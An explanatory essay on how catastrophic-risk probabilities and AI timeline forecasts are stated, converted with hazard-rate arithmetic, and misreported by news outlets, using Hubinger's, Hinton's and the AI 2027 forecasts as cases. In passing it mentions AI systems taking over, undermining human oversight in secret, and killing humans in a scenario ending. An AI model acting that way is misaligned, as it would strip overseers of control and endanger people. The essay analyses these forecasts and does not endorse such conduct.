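# How journalists, officials and the public use, misread and ignore numerical estimates of catastrophic risk

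## What a risk figure says and what it leaves out

A risk figure is a published number for how likely a catastrophe is, or for when a dangerous development will arrive, such as "more than 10% within a decade" or "most likely in 2027". According to *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the mathematics of failure over time began with nineteenth-century maritime and life insurers, who needed it to set profitable rates. Engineers use the same mathematics for machines that break down. More recently, researchers have begun to publish risk figures for unprecedented events, such as human extinction and the arrival of very capable artificial intelligence (AI).

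Those figures now reach a mass audience. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned in a post on X that drew over 110 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. How editors, readers and ministers can use such a number depends on the information that comes with it.

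### The five qualifiers

A newspaper report that a dam above a town has a 5% chance of disaster leaves out five qualifiers: the event, the horizon, any condition, the method and whose estimate it is. The event might be the main wall giving way, or only water spilling over the top. The horizon, meaning the period the probability covers, might be one year or twenty. There may be a condition, an assumption the number depends on, such as that the owner makes no repairs. The method might be a count of failures at similar dams, a computer model or an inspector's hunch. The estimate might come from the owner's engineer or from a campaigner who wants the dam removed. With all five qualifiers, the figure might read: "The county's engineer, after one inspection and a look at the record of similar dams, judges that the main wall has a 5% chance of giving way within twenty years if the owner makes no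 repairs."

A risk figure can mislead if it is given without a time horizon. If a wall is said to have a 5% chance of failing, a reader who assumes that this is a yearly figure will conclude that the wall has a 64% chance of failing within twenty years.

Leaving out a condition can also make consistent figures seem contradictory. Suppose the engineer thinks repairs would cut the twenty-year chance from 5% to 1%, and that the owner is 75% likely to make them. The engineer's overall figure is then 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5%, or 2%. The engineer can truthfully give the owner the 5% figure for what happens without repairs and give the town the overall figure of 2%, but anyone who sees both numbers without their conditions will suspect that the engineer
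 changed their mind or lied.

Real forecasts can include all five. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They think it will likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Their listed methods, several simple extrapolations of recent trends and a filtered version of their own simulation, give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The named forecasters made the final judgement.

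A forecaster's all-things-considered estimate is the final judgement they reach after adjusting a model's output for what the model leaves out, and the two can differ by years. In April 2025, one version of a model gave even odds of a superhuman AI coder by 2027, and another gave even odds by 2028. Eli Lifland, who had helped to build them, gave even odds by 2030 because he allowed for the possibility of missing factors and a poor framework. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* includes both sets of dates, and a reporter could quote either as the group's prediction.

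### What kind of number this is

There are no past human extinctions to count, so a figure like Hubinger's has to be a subjective probability, a number that expresses a person's degree of belief and need not come from counted frequencies or a model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* sets out the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti's definition, which is based on betting. Suppose a ticket pays a dollar if some event happens. If you consider ten cents the fair price, and would buy or sell the ticket at that price, your probability for the event is 10%. The definition includes the fifth qualifier, because de Finetti called this the probability "according to the individual considered" and added that speakers may leave those words out only where there is no ambiguity.

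The betting account of probability works less well when the event is a catastrophe, because the winner may not be able to spend the winnings. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. The usual solution is to ask what price a person considers fair for a bet, whether or not anyone places it.

Subjective probabilities can still be held to standards. A person whose probabilities break the rules of arithmetic will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. An example is giving "A or B" a lower chance than the sum of the chances of A and B when the two can't both happen. But consistency is a weak requirement, since two consistent people can put the same event at 1% and at 90%. Some philosophers therefore also ask for calibration, meaning that about a tenth of the things a person puts at 10%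 come true. A forecaster can build up such a record on rain or elections but not on extinction, so readers have to judge an extinction forecaster by their other work.

Such numbers are also rough. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped pioneer training models on human feedback, published a set of them in *What's the probability of a really bad outcome from AI?* (2023) and advised readers to treat each as having "0.5 significant figures". He wrote that he might answer the same question with 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without any new evidence.

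### What p(doom) means

P(doom) is the informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. The term seems to have started in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a discussion forum, and it spread widely in 2023 after OpenAI released GPT-4. It has no fixed event or time horizon. Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists some of the things people mean by it: that AI kills us within five to ten years, within 80 to 200 years, or at any point in the indefinite future, or that we die shortly after someone builds human-level AI, or shortly after someone builds superintelligence.

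Christiano's list shows how much one person's estimates can vary with the question. Christiano put the probability of an AI takeover, in which AI systems that do not share human values end up governing the world, at 22%. The probability that most humans die within ten years of the building of powerful AI was 20%, with nearly half of that coming from wars and other causes apart from a takeover. The probability that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future in the same ten years was 46%. Christiano wrote the list after quoting a few numbers on a podcast and seeing people misinterpret them. The estimates all assume that people will do their best to prevent the worst outcomes. When asked in the comments about a world that makes no effort to avoid takeover, Christiano raised the chance that AI systems built by humans take over from 15% to about 50%.

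Two people can therefore give very different figures for p(doom) while expecting much the same future. A comment under King's essay imagines Alice, who says 90%, meaning the chance that humans lose control, and Bob, who says 5%, meaning the chance that everyone dies. Bob also thinks loss of control is 95% likely, but Alice comes away believing that he is an optimist.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose warnings about AI are among the bleakest, also dislikes the term "p(doom)". *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces his complaint that the useful number is conditional on what people do, and that people who give the same number may have very different pictures of how things work. The post suggests giving two figures instead, one for superintelligence built soon with present techniques and one that takes everything into account. A commenter objects that developers will not be using present techniques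 by then, so the conditional number could greatly overstate the risk, and that listeners would mistake it for a forecast. The warning about listeners seems right, though it applies equally to any conditional figure quoted without its condition.

It can also be unclear whether a risk figure takes other people's opinions into account. In 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, put the risk at more than 50% as his independent impression, and at 10–20% once he factored in others' views. Either number is an honest answer to "what is your p(doom)?"

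### From a probability to a waiting time

Readers often want to convert "10% in ten years" into a chance for this year, a chance for their children's lifetimes, or a date. The conversion uses the hazard rate, the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. NIST compares it to a car's speedometer, which may show 45 miles an hour at one instant and a different speed the next. Strictly, the hazard rate applies to things that can fail only once, so it suits extinction. Floods recur, so hydrologists describe them by return period, the average interval between events of a given size.

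The simplest assumption is that the hazard rate never changes. Call it λ and divide a period of t years into n short steps. The chance of getting through one step without the event is 1 − λt/n, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − λt/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−λt) as the steps shrink. The chance that the event has happened by time t is the remainder:

P(by t) = 1 − exp(−λt)

NIST's *Exponential* gives two measures of the typical wait for an event that occurs at a constant rate λ. The expected time, or probability-weighted average wait, is the area under the survival curve exp(−λt), which is 1/λ. The median is the time by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. Setting exp(−λt) to one half gives (ln 2)/λ, or about 0.69/λ. The median is shorter because a few very long waits pull the average up.

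Rearranging the formula gives the annual rate implied by a published figure, λ = −ln(1 − P)/t. For 10% in ten years, λ is 0.1054/10, or about 1.05% a year. The table shows this alongside the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate for existential catastrophe, 1 in 6 per century.

| With a constant hazard | 10% in ten years | 1 in 6 per century |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate per year | 1.05% | 0.18% |
| Chance within 4.3 years | 4.4% | 0.8% |
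| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 1.8% |
| Chance within 100 years | 65% | 16.7% |
| Median wait | 66 years | 380 years |
| Mean wait | 95 years | 550 years |

One in six is the bigger fraction, yet on this assumption the other figure implies a hazard almost six times as high. Nor does "10% in ten years" put the event ten years away, or anywhere near it. (Hubinger said "over 10%", so for that estimate 1.05% would be the lowest average hazard over the decade, and the true number might be a good deal higher.)

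### Why the hazard of a new technology is not constant

The table's figures hold only if the hazard is constant. NIST recommends the constant-hazard model for the long middle stretch of a component's life, after early faults have shown up and before wear sets in, and for events such as the arrival of cosmic rays. Under this model, the expected further wait after fifty years without an event is still 95 years, the same as at the start.

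The hazard from a technology still in development, by contrast, changes with what the systems can do, how many people run them and how good the safeguards are. Suppose that no AI system could cause extinction during the next five years, and that the hazard then rises to 2.1% a year for the five after that. The ten-year chance is still 10%, but the chance within 4.3 years is zero instead of the 4.4% that a constant hazard would give. Readers can't work out the shorter-term chance from the published figure unless they know, or guess, how the forecaster spreads the risk over time.

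Assuming a constant hazard also makes the event certain eventually, which few forecasters would accept. Christiano puts nearly all the probability of takeover within ten years of the building of powerful AI, so his hazard rises and then falls away. (Those ten years don't correspond to a calendar period, because the date when they start is unknown.) A person can consistently believe that there is a 10% chance of extinction within ten years and hardly any additional chance afterwards, in which case the mean wait of 95 years is wrong.

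### Mode, median and mean

Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level are usually stated as a year, which can summarise a range of possibilities in several ways. The modal year is the one judged most likely. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. Both equal the mean in a symmetrical bell curve, but the three usually differ for waiting times, which are seldom symmetrical because an event cannot arrive before now but can take a very long time.

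A common lopsided shape is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. It suits someone who thinks that "twice as long as my best guess" and "half as long" are equally plausible. Suppose the median is 5 years and the spread of the logarithm, σ, is 1. The mode is the median times exp(−σ²), or 1.8 years. The mean, by the formula in ReliaWiki's *Lognormal Distribution Functions*, is the median times exp(σ²/2), or 8.2 years. A forecaster with these beliefs can therefore truthfully answer "in about two years", "in five" or "in eight". The event has a 16% chance of happening by the mode and a 69% chance of happening by the mean.

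The most likely year for a catastrophe can still have a very low probability. Under the constant hazard of 1.05% a year, the most likely year is always the first, with a probability of about 1%.

A real forecast has the same shape. Ord's essay *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, describes the distribution that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project held earlier in 2026 for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its mode was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the middle 80% of the distribution ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. The year in the title of *AI 2027*, the best-known AI scenario, was also a mode. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explained this in a note they added seven months after publication, and said their medians were somewhat later.

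Ord thinks no single number adequately describes such a curve, because almost everyone hears "4 years" as "between 3 and 5 years". AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving at least two points, such as the years by which the chance reaches 20% and 80%. This takes a few more words but shows readers how wide the forecast is.

### The trouble with "never"

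The mean time until an event is infinite if there is any chance, even one in a million, that the event never happens. If q is that chance and m is the average wait in the cases where the event does happen, the mean is (1 − q) × m + q × ∞. *What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline* points out that anyone who allows some chance that human-level AI never arrives, for instance because of a ban or an earlier catastrophe, has no finite mean arrival date to report. They can instead report the conditional mean, m, which leaves out the "never" cases, or the median, which is finite as long as "never" has a probability below 50%. The forecasting site Metaculus and the research group Epoch AI use medians, as do most others who specify what their year refers to.

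A forecast of a catastrophe often has no median date. Someone who puts the total chance of extinction from AI at 10% thinks there is a 90% chance it never happens, so there is no date by which the chance reaches one half. The simplest way to state that forecast is as a probability and a time horizon, which is a good reason to be suspicious when a headline turns an extinction estimate into a year.

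### Using, misreading and ignoring

People use a risk figure when they take it into account, with its qualifiers, in forming a belief or making a decision. They can do this without agreeing with it. A minister who asks how Hubinger arrived at 10%, finds the answer weak and gives the number little weight has still used it. People misread a figure when they mistake the event, time horizon, conditions or method behind it, or whose estimate it is. For example, someone might hear "over 10% within the next decade" and understand that extinction is ten years away. People ignore a figure when they carry on as though nobody had published it.

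It is not always easy to tell whether someone has used, misread or ignored a figure. Ord expects many government ministers, on hearing that credible dates for transformative AI span decades, to pick the date they like best and plan only for that one. Forethought's essay compares them to a mayor who learns that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and who carries on as if it won't because the experts find that outcome credible too. The mayor could repeat the figure correctly, but it has no effect on the town's plans, so this is closer to ignoring the figure than to misreading it. The council's minutes would probably still record that the mayor had considered the risk.

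Behaviour alone seldom shows whether people used, misread or ignored a risk figure. A government that does nothing about a 2% risk may have weighed it against the cost of acting, mistaken a yearly figure for one covering a century, or never opened the document. To tell which happened, someone has to find out what the officials read and what reasons they gave.

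## How news reports shorten a figure

Evan Hubinger gave his estimate in one sentence of a short post on X. Within about a week, writers had lowered the number, moved the deadline earlier, added a condition and attributed the estimate to another man. Many others reported the same post correctly, so comparing the articles can show which qualifiers writers drop and where in an article they drop them.

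### What Hubinger wrote

In a resignation thread posted on 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade", but gave no probability. Hubinger replied within hours, and Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed the reply in full. Hubinger said Coxon was correct and wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a way to solve alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) for superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), and was not clearly on track to find one.

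In a second post, which Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* also quotes, Hubinger said he considered the risk from current models low, as Anthropic's latest risk report had also concluded. He was worried about "superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build ever more capable successors. According to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*, the company's "low" rating is based partly on the models' limited ability to undermine human oversight in secret. The next generation of models could lack that limit, so a low risk today is consistent with a risk above 10% over ten years.

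The sentence with the number is ambiguous, because "it" refers back to a claim about what AI *could* do. Hubinger may have meant a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone, or a more than 10% chance that AI becomes able to. These probabilities can be very different. Someone who gives AI a 60% chance of becoming able to kill everyone within ten years, and a 20% chance of doing so if it is able, gives extinction a probability of only 12%. Since Hubinger was backing a warning about people dying, the first reading is much more likely, and Axios later reported the figure as the odds of human extinction.

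The post gives three of the five qualifiers (the event, the horizon and whose estimate it is). Hubinger did not give a method or say whether he assumed anything about what companies or governments will do. He switched from "we" to "I personally", presenting the belief that AI could kill everyone as one that colleagues share and the number as his own.

### The versions compared

Tom's Hardware stayed close to the post with a headline that begins *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* and goes on to give the ten-year horizon and the speaker's job. CBS News left out the horizon in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The Alaska radio station 650 KENI left out the number in *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could 'Kill All Humans' Soon* (2026). Maxwell (2026) dropped "more than" in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All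 Humans'*, published on the San Francisco news site SFist. Chen (2026), on the technology site Auton AI News, also dropped "more than" and changed the horizon from ten years to 2030 in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*. A week after the post, Shendruk (2026) told readers of the newsletter Not-Ship to disregard the number in *Stop trusting the extinction math*.

The first four columns of the table describe the headlines, and the last describes the articles under them.

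| | Number | Event | Horizon | Whose estimate | Article text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's posts | More than 10% | AI "could kill all humans" | Next decade | His own | Present risk is low |
| Tom's Hardware | More than 10% | AI could kill all humans | Next 10 years | Anthropic safety researcher | Same figure, called a "revelation" |
| Fox Business | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Next decade | Anthropic researcher | Both posts, word for word |
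| CBS News | More than 10% | AI could kill all humans | None | Anthropic researcher | Opening sentence adds the decade |
| Axios | None | AI could kill all humans | None | "Anthropic insiders" | "This decade", then the full quotation |
| 650 KENI | None | AI could kill all humans | "Soon" | Anthropic researcher | More than 10%, a decade, low present risk |
| Maxwell | 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years | Anthropic researcher | Full quotation, plus "without proper safeguards" |
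| Chen | 10% | AI kills us | By 2030 | Coxon | Number, horizon and speaker all correct |
| Shendruk | None | Extinction | None | None | Correct quotation, then "by 2030" |

A news report can drop "could" without harm if it keeps the number, as Fox Business did, because the number already expresses the uncertainty. Dropping the number and keeping "could", as the 650 KENI headline did, is worse because readers can't tell whether the researcher meant one chance in a million or nine in ten.

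"More than 10%" gives only a minimum. It could mean 11% or 60%, although people who mean 60% seldom put it that way. Maxwell and Chen turned Hubinger's "more than 10%" into an estimate of exactly 10%, which makes him sound less worried than he is.

### From "the next decade" to "by 2030"

"Decade" can mean any ten years or a calendar decade. Hubinger's "next decade" runs to September 2036, while Coxon's "end of the decade" falls at the end of 2029 or 2030, depending on how one counts. Hubinger had begun by calling Coxon correct, so readers saw the two periods together, and several writers confused them. Axios' first report opens by saying that three Anthropic researchers warned AI could destroy humans "this decade", which fits Coxon's period but not Hubinger's. Chen's headline combines Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline. Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All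 Within a Decade'* combines Coxon's words with Hubinger's period inside quotation marks.

Shendruk's slip is the most surprising. She quoted "within the next decade" correctly, but a few paragraphs later described the same estimate as the chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. Her article calls the number "a hunch with a percent sign", so she wasn't trying to make it more frightening. The Rundown AI did tell readers that Hubinger's forecast covers a longer period than Coxon's.

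If the hazard is constant, the change raises the chance by the end of 2030 from 4.4% to 10%. That makes the yearly hazard about 2.3 times as high, which would imply a 22% chance over the full ten years.

But Hubinger considers the present risk low, so the yearly risk he has in mind presumably rises during the decade. If he expects superintelligence as early as 2028, most of the risk might fall before 2031, and "by 2030" would be nearly right by accident. Neither post gives a date for superintelligence.

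### An added condition and a missing "yet"

Maxwell's opening sentence puts the chance at 10% "in the future — without proper safeguards". Hubinger stated no such condition. The condition is an understandable inference from his remark that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, but it changes what the number means. An unconditional estimate, like the engineer's overall figure for the dam, already allows for the chance of a fix. Suppose there is an even chance that someone finds good safeguards in time, and that they would remove the risk entirely. An overall figure of 10% would then mean 20% without safeguards. Maxwell's version therefore makes a world without safeguards look safer than Hubinger's figure implies. It also suggests that safeguards would remove the 10% risk, though Hubinger may have included some risk that they fail.

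Other writers altered Hubinger's remark about the plan. He wrote that Anthropic does "not yet" have one, but Chen dropped the "yet" and put "no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" in quotation marks. TechSpot told readers that Anthropic has no plan for what to do "if it happens", which suggests an emergency response, but Hubinger was discussing unfinished research that might prevent the emergency.

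### From one man's view to a finding

The clearest misattribution of the estimate is in Chen's headline, which attributes the 10% warning to Coxon. Chen's list of key takeaways, directly below the headline, credits Coxon with the deadline and Hubinger with the 10% figure.

A less obvious change is in the words used to introduce the estimate. Hubinger wrote "I personally think", but Tom's Hardware called the estimate a "revelation" and Chen called it an "admission". Another Axios article, Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), reported that researchers had "acknowledged" a non-zero chance of AI killing off humanity. People reveal, admit and acknowledge things that are already true, so these words present an opinion as a fact that insiders had been withholding. Tom's Hardware also compared the chance to the New York Jets' slightly higher odds of reaching the playoffs, as if the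 two numbers were the same kind of estimate.

Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* departed furthest from the original statement, treating an Anthropic employee's estimate of a danger as the company's threat to cause it.

Some reports made the warnings milder. PBS News' *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story, changed Coxon's claim about what "the people building AI" believe to one about what "some" of them believe, and softened the danger to AI that "could threaten human life". A preference for alarming headlines can't explain these changes or the omission of "more than".

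Several outlets made clear that the figure was Hubinger's own estimate. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* said it was not a company forecast and pointed out that subjective probabilities for unprecedented events are not measurements. NDTV's *Can AI Kill All Humans Within Next Decade?* distinguished Hubinger's view from Anthropic's official position. Fortune (2026) reported that Samuel Marks, a colleague who added his own warning, had said he was posting in a personal capacity. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'* covered the figure, the ten-year period, the low present risk and the worry about self-improvement in a few sentences, so even a short report can include all four.

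### Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20%

Hinton's best-known number is a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction. He got it by adjusting his independent impression of more than 50% to account for other people's views. Axios and Scribner both give the 10–20% without mentioning the adjustment, so their readers will mistake it for his independent impression.

News reports often give the figure with a thirty-year horizon. In late 2024 NDTV's *10-20% Chance...": 'Godfather Of AI' Warns Tech Could Wipe Out Humanity* reported on an interview on BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme, and wrote that Hinton saw a 10–20% chance of extinction within three decades, up from an earlier 10%. NDTV quotes his answer when the BBC asked whether his views had changed: "Not really, 10% to 20%." In NDTV's article, the thirty years appear only in the reporter's own words.

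The supposed increase is just as doubtful, because Hinton's answer begins with "Not really". Someone who remembered only his "more than 50%" figure could have reported the same answer as a steep fall. Both apparent changes come from comparing numbers that Hinton reached in different ways.

In August 2026 Hinton told CNN, in remarks that Scribner quotes, that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". A month later the BBC asked him about the Anthropic warnings. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he replied that a 10% risk of human extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate". The figure no longer included Hubinger's "more than" or his ten-year period.

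"Reaffirm" overstates that reply, which is weak support for Hubinger's number. Hinton's public figure already reflects other researchers' opinions, so a reader who treats his estimate and theirs as independent counts some of the same opinions twice.

### Dario Amodei's 25% and the lists of names

In September 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". The phrase has no time frame, and it could cover extinction, a permanent dictatorship or an economic collapse. A year later Axios listed the 25% directly after Hinton's estimate for human extinction and an estimate from Elon Musk. Windows Central had by then reported it as a 25% chance "of AI dooming us all", in an article whose web address links the same 25% to job losses.

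The choice of event could easily reverse a ranking. If extinction made up a fifth of the bad futures Amodei had in mind, his figure for extinction would be 5%, which would put him below Hinton instead of above.

Shendruk's newsletter has a typical list, a table of each person's name, job and number. She defines p(doom) as the probability that AI causes human extinction. The table puts Amodei at 10–25%, Musk at 10–30%, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety above 80% and Eliezer Yudkowsky above 95%. For Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, it lists "more than 0%", which is too vague to be much of an estimate. The table omits the event each person meant, the time horizon and the year they gave the number.

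Scribner's list is more careful, because it follows a warning that people mean different things by "doom". But Scribner doesn't say which meaning belongs to which number, so the reader still can't compare Amodei's 10–25% with the 99.99% of Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher. The article is about AI killing everyone, but it also includes a chart from an expert survey, with likelihoods of up to 21.5% for catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030. That is a third kind of event, over a much shorter period.

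These lists also favour people who are willing to name a number. Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, said only that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Scribner included the remark in a list written as sentences, but it could not be ranked in a table ordered by percentage. Musk's figure also varies between lists. It is "as high as 20%" in Axios, "around 20%" in Scribner and a range reaching 30% in Shendruk.

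### Why the qualifiers disappear

The limited space in a headline explains why writers leave out qualifiers, but not why they add false information. CBS News used twelve words and gave no time horizon. Tom's Hardware needed eighteen to include the number, the event, the ten years and the speaker, followed by a dash and ten more words about Coxon. "By 2030" is also two words shorter than "within the next decade". Yet Fox Business fitted an accurate version into fifteen words, and Chen's ten-word headline included the wrong man's name.

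Short versions also circulate without the article. The summary that CBS News supplies for search results and link previews omits the ten-year time frame, as the headline does, but the article's opening sentence includes it. One reader, lamplighter (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher says More Than 10% Chance AI 'could Kill All Humans'*, posted both the headline and that sentence to the discussion site Drudge Retort, so people there could see the time frame.

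Copying from other reports can spread mistakes, but secondhand reports can also be accurate. Fox Business dated Coxon's Tuesday thread to Sunday, and Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* repeated both the text and the wrong day. But tbreak, a small site that worked from The Verge's coverage, kept the number and the decade and said the estimate was personal, not an industry consensus. The Rundown AI relied partly on other outlets and was more precise about the two horizons than Axios, which had the original posts.

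A story can also go out of date while it circulates. In May 2026 *Fortune* published *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), with a headline that ends in "within 10 years". The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* points out that the interview behind the *Fortune* story had appeared in the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2025, so about seven months of the ten years had already passed. The "godfather" was Yoshua Bengio, but journalists also use the nickname for Hinton, so anyone who read only the headline could have attributed the warning to the wrong man.

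## How a forecast year becomes a deadline

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025 as a story in dated episodes. Their launch announcement, *Our first project* from the AI Futures Project, gave the main dates. In the story, AI completely automates coding in early 2027, and an intelligence explosion follows late that year, as AI systems improve AI systems faster and faster. The story then splits into two endings. In one, AI kills all humans by mid-2030, and in the other, developers slow down and things turn out fairly well.

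A forecaster can spread belief over several decades, but someone writing a scenario has to choose when each event happens. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the AI 2027 group had seen no good scenarios that tried to follow events all the way through.

### What 2027 meant at publication

*AI 2027* takes its name from its authors' mode, the single year they thought most likely, but their medians were later. Co-author Scott Alexander acknowledged this on launch day in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had slipped from 2027 to 2028 during the project, but the team kept 2027 because it was still his mode "(and because it would be annoying to change)". Alexander and others on the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading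 the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about a one-in-five chance that events would move at least that quickly.

AI Futures Project later collected Kokotajlo and Lifland's median forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the group defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some early entries are reconstructions, such as the 2070 entry, which is a guess at the median implied by Kokotajlo's estimate of a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040.

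| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 (drafting begins) | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The story's central year was originally one forecaster's median. His median changed during the writing but the story's year did not, so the year ended up as only his mode, the single year he considered most likely. The two forecasters' estimates were eleven years apart when drafting began and three years apart at publication, but the title doesn't reflect either gap.

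Most people first heard of the scenario through someone else's introduction. On the podcast Interesting Times, Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* introduced Kokotajlo as a "herald of the apocalypse" and told listeners that some kind of machine god may be with us "by 2027". The "may" is fair, but Douthat gave no probability.

### The delay of January 2026

At the end of 2025 the group released a new forecasting model, and within days newspapers reported that it had pushed back its forecast of catastrophe. The *Irish Examiner* also ran the *Guardian*'s article, under the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The article put autonomous coding in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027", and superintelligence in 2034. It mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines. Further down, it quoted Kokotajlo saying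 that their timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and "now they are a bit longer still", so readers who got that far could tell that the delay was smaller than the opening suggested.

Other outlets departed further from the forecast. Inc.'s *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) begins by claiming that Kokotajlo predicted the end of the world for April 2027. Neither of the scenario's endings has humanity going extinct then. The writer may have combined the month of publication, April, with the year in the scenario's title. TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) calls the forecast a deadline in its headline. It also changes the scenario's extinction date from "mid-2030" to "the mid-2030s", which moves the event about five years later. The headline of eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*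 (2026) presents a forecaster's change of mind as extra time for humanity.

The reports also described the revision as a delay to human extinction, but Kokotajlo and his colleagues had mainly changed the date when AI could take over software engineering and then surpass human experts. The new forecast gave no date for extinction, as the *Guardian* itself noted.

The AI Futures Project replied with a post that sorted the mistakes into three kinds. The *Guardian*, *Inc.* and the *Daily Mirror* had wrongly implied that the group was once confident that a milestone would be reached in 2027. *AI 2027* had stressed its uncertainty several times.

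The second mistake was to compare an old mode with a new figure that was not a mode. The *Washington Post* compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median. It also compared the old mode with the date the new model gives when every input is set to its median, as did the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and the *Mirror*. That date need not be anyone's median. For example, suppose a project has two independent stages, each equally likely to take 1, 2 or 10 years. The median for each stage is 2 years, so a model run on median inputs gives a total of 4 years. But only four of the nine equally likely combinations finish within 4 years, and the other five take 11 years or more, so the true median is 11 years.

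The third mistake was attributing the estimate to the wrong person. The model's website opened with Lifland's settings, but the same four newspapers reported the resulting dates as Kokotajlo's, even though a note in the top left corner of the page explained whose settings they were.

The group accepted part of the blame. It called the comparison of mode and median wrong "but tricky", because it had not reported its new mode or its old medians very prominently. It added that people other than journalists had also struggled to follow how its views had changed, and it changed the website to open with Kokotajlo's settings. The group seems right to have accepted some blame, since the old mode was the title of the work and reporters had to search for the old medians, if they knew these existed.

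On a fair comparison, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved later by about two and a half years, from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's by about three and a half. Inc. reported a seven-year delay, saying that Kokotajlo now expected superintelligence in 2034 instead of 2027. The 2034 date appears to have come from Lifland's settings.

### The forecasts shorten again

The next three updates all moved the forecasts earlier. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their medians for AGI moved about a year and a half earlier, which reversed more than half of Kokotajlo's "delay". New models had done better than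 they expected on a test of long coding tasks, and Kokotajlo now thought that AI would need to manage one-year tasks, not three-year tasks, to replace the engineers.

In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave three dates each for the Automated Coder instead of one.

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
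| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three men nearly agree on the earliest plausible date but differ by forty years on the latest. The headline "as soon as 2027" would be accurate for all of them but would leave out almost all of their disagreement.

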